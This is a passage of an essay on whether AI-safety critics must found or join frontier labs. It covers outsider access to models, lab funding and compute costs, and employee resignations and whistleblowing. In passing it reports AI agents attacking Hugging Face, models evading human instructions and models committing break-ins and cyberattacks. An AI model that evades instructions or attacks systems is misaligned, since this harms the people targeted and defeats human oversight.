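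Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, thought this was a terrible idea. Supporters of the state-law ban hadn't found even 50 Senate votes, and another attempt would probably need 60. Each exemption added to win Democratic votes would lose Republican ones. He also thought that campaigners who abandoned their allies would struggle to find new ones, and that there was only weak evidence that a similar fund for the cryptocurrency industry had swung elections. He preferred a federal safety law that overrode only state laws on the same narrow subject.

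Events in 2026 seem to support Hashim on timing. WPXI reports that pressure for a slowdown mounted after several AI models appeared to evade human instructions. Concern about frontier safety had grown, contrary to Leicht's expectation, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably did more to raise it than any petition.

### "You can't see what we see"

The labs' strongest reply to their critics is that outsiders can't examine the systems they are arguing about. Outsiders lack the newest models, the computing power to run large experiments, and the internal records that show how fast a lab is progressing.

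METR's review gives this reply some support. TheZvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the company's rate of progress hadn't changed. The acceleration became clear only when METR added unreleased models to the graph. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year.

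A few months earlier, METR (2026) had tried to estimate the effect from outside. If a researcher used to spend half her time writing code, and AI now lets her produce eight times as much, a standard economic formula implies that her total output rises by a factor of 8 to the power 0.5, or about 2.8. The factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. But METR noted that AI may also write wordier code, in which case eight times as many lines would mean much less than eight times as much work. Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle that. These figures describe one researcher's output, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1.9 for the company's progress, but they show how much an outsider has to guess.

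Embedded evaluators should reduce the guessing. McCandlish calls METR's review a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful, although the review was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised. But the lab still decides what evaluators see and publish. TheZvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted report. If legislators kept the report secret, they could read the evidence without exposing it to competitors.

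Outsiders can also study open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. A university team can retrain such a model or examine its internals, which most customers of a closed model can't do. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier, which is close enough for much alignment research.

But the gap may matter more than it used to. If the whole frontier has sped up as much as Anthropic, four months now contain nearly as much progress as eight months did a year ago. Labs also use unreleased models internally, so the real frontier is further ahead than the public one. And even with free weights, outsiders need money for the computers to run a very large model thousands of times. A government can help, as Britain does by giving AISI priority on public supercomputers.

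Disclosure laws can make labs share some internal information. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, and companies may remove trade secrets from what they publish. Some developers will fight even modest requirements. xAI is trying to block another California law, which requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge at a hearing on 18 November and cited earlier decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, but had not yet ruled.

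Critics also object that the labs put the burden of proof on the wrong side. MIRI's reply to OpenAI argues that a company which thinks its product might kill everyone has to show that it won't, rather than leaving outsiders to prove that it will. The same writer compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer. Researchers can also learn from history and from existing systems, and no rule of science obliges anyone to run an experiment that might kill everyone.

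Comparing AI companies to tobacco companies is a little unfair, since cigarette makers denied a danger that AI companies openly discuss. The argument about the burden of proof is stronger, and outsiders can make it without access to any model. Access matters much more for writing rules. A regulator who wants to require a waiting period for models that greatly speed up AI research needs to know how much each model speeds it up, and at present only the labs and the outsiders they invite can measure that.

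The European Commission could try to combine technical expertise with legal power by appointing evaluators with METR's skills. They would have a legal right to examine the model, and a developer that refused them would risk a fine. Trade secrets would still limit what the public could read, but the developer would no longer decide alone what the regulator could see.

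## Does a critic have to join or found a lab?

None of the attorneys general, evaluators and legislators who put pressure on the labs had a lab of their own. People who run labs still sometimes tell critics to build something better. A few critics have done so, and many more have had to decide whether to work for a lab they fear.

### What "build your own" can mean

Amodei has given this advice most fully. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, an interview from late 2024, he calls it "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". He thinks people with a different vision should leave with colleagues they trust and pursue it. He says other companies will copy the result if customers and researchers like it, and that this will change those companies more than an employee arguing with the boss would.

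Altman said something similar about Musk in February 2025, after Musk bid $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI: "I wish he would just compete by building a better product" (Advisor Perspectives, *OpenAI’s Altman Says Musk ‘Probably Just Trying to Slow Us Down’*, 2025). Musk already ran xAI, so Altman was asking a rival to drop his lawsuits and takeover bids, not answering a point about safety.

A listener could take "build your own" to mean that a criticism is false unless the critic can do better, that the critic must show a better course exists, or that the critic would do more good by competing. Neither man claimed that only people who build AGI may criticise it.

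A criticism can be true whatever the critic has built. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The survey evidence settled the matter, so METR would have been right even if nobody there could train a model. Experience does affect how much to trust someone on a question outsiders can't check, such as how hard a safeguard would be to add. In that case the lab can explain the difficulty, which would be more useful than pointing out that the critic has no lab.

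It is fairer to ask critics for a better alternative when they tell a lab what to do than when they only point out a problem. A critic who says "this model hides its mistakes" doesn't need to offer an alternative, but one who says "you should not release it" does, because releasing it might be the least bad option. The critic can answer by describing something the lab could actually do, with evidence that it would turn out better.

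William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, accepts in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a lab can't realistically send everyone home. He proposes that each lab write down in advance when it would stop racing, and then move its effort from making models smarter to making those of a fixed ability more reliable. Anthropic held back Mythos for months and moved senior capabilities researchers to safety while staying at the front, which suggests that a lab can do at least part of this.

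Labs should have to make the same comparison for their own plans. Saunders wants any company that imposes a serious risk on the public to show that the benefits are much larger than the risk, perhaps ten times larger, because its estimates may be wrong. He also wants independent people to check the company's case. A lab that hasn't made such a case for its own plan holds its critics to a higher standard than itself when it demands a better plan from them.

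Whether a critic would do more good by competing depends on the critic. Alex Bores got an AI safety bill through New York's legislature, and there is no reason to think he would have achieved more by training a language model. It is more plausible that a famous AI researcher would do more good by competing, but she would need evidence that she could reach the frontier, that rivals would copy her safety practices, and that the benefit would outweigh the harm from extra competition. She would also have to compare competing with what else she could do in those years.

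Amodei describes founding a lab as a "clean experiment", but it isn't clean in the scientific sense, because METR and the British government were also promoting safety frameworks when OpenAI published its own.

### Who can afford to build one?

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first big funding round, in 2021. In November 2026 it raised nearly a thousand times as much. Anthropic (2026) reports that it received about $91.6 billion from its listing, after the banks bought extra shares, and another $26 billion from a private sale.

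Much of a frontier lab's money goes on computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom, together roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

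The company has also outgrown the small team that Amodei recommends starting with. It had nearly 1,000 employees in late 2024. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) puts the number at roughly 5,000 in June 2026.

Well-known researchers can still raise a lot of money quickly. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 research labs founded within two years. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, and his company, Discovery Loop, has already raised $1.2 billion with a staff of 43, according to UA.News' *Jeff Dean's AI startup raises $1.2 billion*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead founded a nonprofit, LawZero. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries gave it 300 million Canadian dollars.

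The table shows how long each sum would have paid for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in early 2026.

| Lab | Money raised | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 new labs together | $23 billion | 15 months |
| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | Just over 5 months |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | 40 days |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 24 days |
| LawZero | C$300 million | Less than a week |

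This comparison exaggerates the cost of entry, because Anthropic uses many of its computers to serve customers, and a new lab has no customers. TheZvi also points out that Anthropic has spent very little of what it raised. At the end of June 2026 it held about $9.4 billion less than its investors had put in, because customers were paying for most of its growth. A founder with famous colleagues and $10 billion might therefore reach the frontier if customers arrived quickly. Very few critics are in that position, so for the rest, "build your own" can only mean joining a lab that somebody else controls.

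A founder who does raise the money takes on the pressures she was criticising. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Amazon $110 billion through 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. Discussing the risk of overestimating demand, Amodei said on a podcast that if growth is "5x a year instead of 10x a year, then you go bankrupt", Hindustan Times reports. Someone who founded a lab because others released models too hastily would soon have to release her own on schedule to pay for computers ordered years before.

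Her investors may also want haste because they sell to the lab. The seven companies that bought Anthropic's $26 billion of private shares are the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, and the cloud providers Google and Microsoft. They can gain both when Anthropic's shares rise and when it orders more computing power. Their shares carry no votes, but a lab that slowed down would disappoint them as both shareholders and suppliers.

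Bengio made LawZero a nonprofit to protect it from such pressure. It is building an AI system to monitor and restrain companies' AI agents, so it doesn't have to win customers from Anthropic or OpenAI. It may still need very capable models to supervise the most capable agents, and C$300 million won't buy much computing power at frontier prices. Even so, LawZero shows that a critic can build something useful without starting another competitor in the race to AGI.

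### The lab after the next one

*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, satirizes the advice that critics should found their own lab. It begins with complaints that real critics make, such as that Anthropic is rushing ahead and gives safety laws only lukewarm support. It then proposes that worried staff leave to start a safer frontier lab, and jokes that this has "literally never happened before", when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic partly over safety concerns.

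The imaginary lab would have a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive, and a big technology company to supply its computers, both of which OpenAI has already tried. The lab would also have a voluntary scaling policy, with some "wiggle room" in case the race became too competitive. Anthropic has used the wiggle room in its own policy.

If distrust of the existing labs is a good enough reason to found a new one, it is also a good enough reason for the new lab's unhappy staff to found another, and so on. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Each new lab is one more company that would have to agree before they could all stop racing.

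A defender can reply that each lab might be better than the last. Anthropic's safety grades are slightly higher than OpenAI's, though xAI, which Musk founded after co-founding OpenAI, scored far lower than OpenAI. The regress therefore doesn't prove that the next lab would fail, but it does mean that a founder needs a reason why hers should be the last. She could start by saying, before raising any money, what would convince her that her lab had failed.

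### Who takes the job if she doesn't?

For most critics, the practical question is whether to take a job at a lab. The effect of refusing depends partly on replaceability, the extent to which the lab would get the same work from somebody else. If the lab would hire an equally good researcher the next day, one person's refusal changes little.

Suppose a critic turns down a capabilities post, and the lab has an 80% chance of filling it with someone who would do 90% as much work. On average the lab still gets 72% of the work she would have done, so it loses 28%. If it hires the substitute from a rival, the rival now has a vacancy, and the industry as a whole loses more than that lab does.

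The same arithmetic applies to safety jobs. If the substitute would be 90% as useful, her joining adds only 28% of the safety work she does. If good safety researchers are scarce and the substitute would be half as useful, it adds 60%. People tend to use this argument selectively. A capabilities researcher may say that somebody else would do the harm anyway, but safety researchers seldom discount their own work in the same way.

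Labs treat their best people as hard to replace. Amodei says he would rather have 100 brilliant, committed staff than 1,000 of whom only 200 fit that description. He also credits a "single digit number of people" with driving the field forward by showing that larger models work better. If he is right, a few refusals could have slowed AI considerably. Employees' bargaining power may not last, because the labs are trying to automate research, so those who want to use the threat of leaving have a reason to do so soon.

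Critics of Anthropic say that dozens of its capabilities researchers would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google. These researchers work at Anthropic because they think the world is safer with it at the frontier. Whether their work does good depends on whether that general argument for taking part is right. If it is wrong, a brilliant researcher who is hard to replace does more harm than an ordinary one.

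Safety staff can achieve things inside a lab that outsiders can't. Saunders describes an early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that didn't say whether the company would release a model it knew to be at the most dangerous level. A senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release models at the top two levels unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and the company agreed. Outsiders couldn't have objected in time because they hadn't seen the draft.

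But the chief executive kept the main say over whether a model was safe enough. The people who spoke up in that discussion won a written rule, but by the time Saunders wrote his essay, many or all of them had left and weren't there to insist on it.

### Resigning, and being free to say why

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained publicly that his team had lacked computing power. OpenAI didn't publish the figures that would have settled the matter, and it broke up the team rather than simply replacing him. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month to continue similar research. His move may have helped safety research if Anthropic gave him more computing power, but it also helped one competitor at another's expense.

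Saunders had planned to leave quietly to avoid making trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. He changed his mind because of OpenAI's exit agreement, in which the company threatened to take back shares from departing critics. The shares could be worth millions of dollars, and Saunders says OpenAI kept the terms secret from current employees and refused to negotiate. He also saw that the company could dismiss a dissenting member of its safety advisory group, then use the shares to stop that person from telling the public or the government why.

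Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign in 2024, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported on them. This is probably the clearest success of that year's resignations, because every later employee could speak more easily. Kokotajlo then started the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose risk estimates Gan used in his model of the race.

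Shares can discourage criticism even without a special clause. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* says the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Any of them who publicly called the company reckless might reduce the value of their own savings and their friends'. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, told Hindustan Times he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but no one can offer him that trade, because one person's criticism would almost certainly change the odds by far less than 1%.

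Confidentiality rules can also keep people quiet, especially if the rules are unclear. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of misusing confidential information. They denied it in an open letter, according to Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026). Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's sensitive email in an account she could use for recruiting, and told him immediately. The letter also discusses work by Korbak and Balesni on outside evaluation and oversight of advanced AI.

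The three say OpenAI used to encourage dissent but now punishes behaviour that was once normal, without making its rules clear enough. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Either way, other employees may become more cautious, because they don't know which conversations with outside experts could get them fired.

Labs have good reasons to keep some secrets, because an employee who published a better training method might speed up every rival. The best protection is therefore a safe way to report dangers to officials without publishing technical details. Saunders wanted the law to protect employees who warn of critical harm even if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 now provides some of that protection.

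### Coxon's week, and the employees' letter

Jacob Coxon had fewer of these constraints when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked there for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

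Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he was repeating in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what people inside the labs fear, but weak evidence that Anthropic had done anything it denied doing.

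His post drew more than 115 million views, and other insiders soon joined him. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Four days after the resignation, the leaders of four labs agreed that development should slow.

Coxon deserves only part of the credit. Anthropic disclosed another break-in by its models the same week, and researchers linked OpenAI's agents to a further cyberattack. Coxon himself wrote that incidents like the one at Hugging Face had made agreement between American labs more feasible, according to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He probably had more effect on the timing and the size of the audience than on what the labs' leaders believed.

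The April Fools' post had joked that governments would surely take decisive action if researchers quit in public and put the risk of doom above 10%. Together, Coxon and Hubinger did roughly that. Trump replied that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail America needed, and the accord he signed with six companies later that month was voluntary.

Coxon was a core contributor to GPT-4o and spent three years on pretraining. A friend had urged him to stop because the work might be dangerous for the world, and he had noticed when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, but he carried on. His experience helped make people listen to him. Still, joining a lab to learn how it works and resign loudly later is a poor plan for a young critic, because she would certainly be helping to build the models in the meantime and couldn't count on anyone noticing when she left. Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo had all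 spoken out by the end of 2024, and they caused far less alarm than Coxon did.

Employees can also speak out together without resigning. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026. A company would find it much harder to punish hundreds of signatories than one, but it doesn't lose any labor when they sign. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023, which helped bring Altman back. The 1,100 signatories came from a much larger workforce, and even if they had all worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its staff. OpenAI did pause some work in the summer of 2026, but the attack on Hugging Face is enough to explain the pause.

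### Staying out, or knowing when to leave

Saunders asks researchers to consider government or independent organisations before joining a lab. If all the talented people work for the companies, he argues, nobody else will understand the technology well enough to take part in decisions about it. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation, in August 2026. Critics who never join a lab don't add to its capabilities, and they have no shares to lose or secrecy agreement to obey. But they can't object to a draft policy before it becomes final, so someone who could do that effectively may still do more good inside.

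A critic who joins a lab should decide before she starts what would make her leave. Saunders lists warning signs such as managers hiding important information from her, cutting her off from power or failing to correct bad decisions. He thinks leaving is usually the safest response. The signs will be easier to recognise if she writes them down before she has colleagues she likes and shares about to vest.
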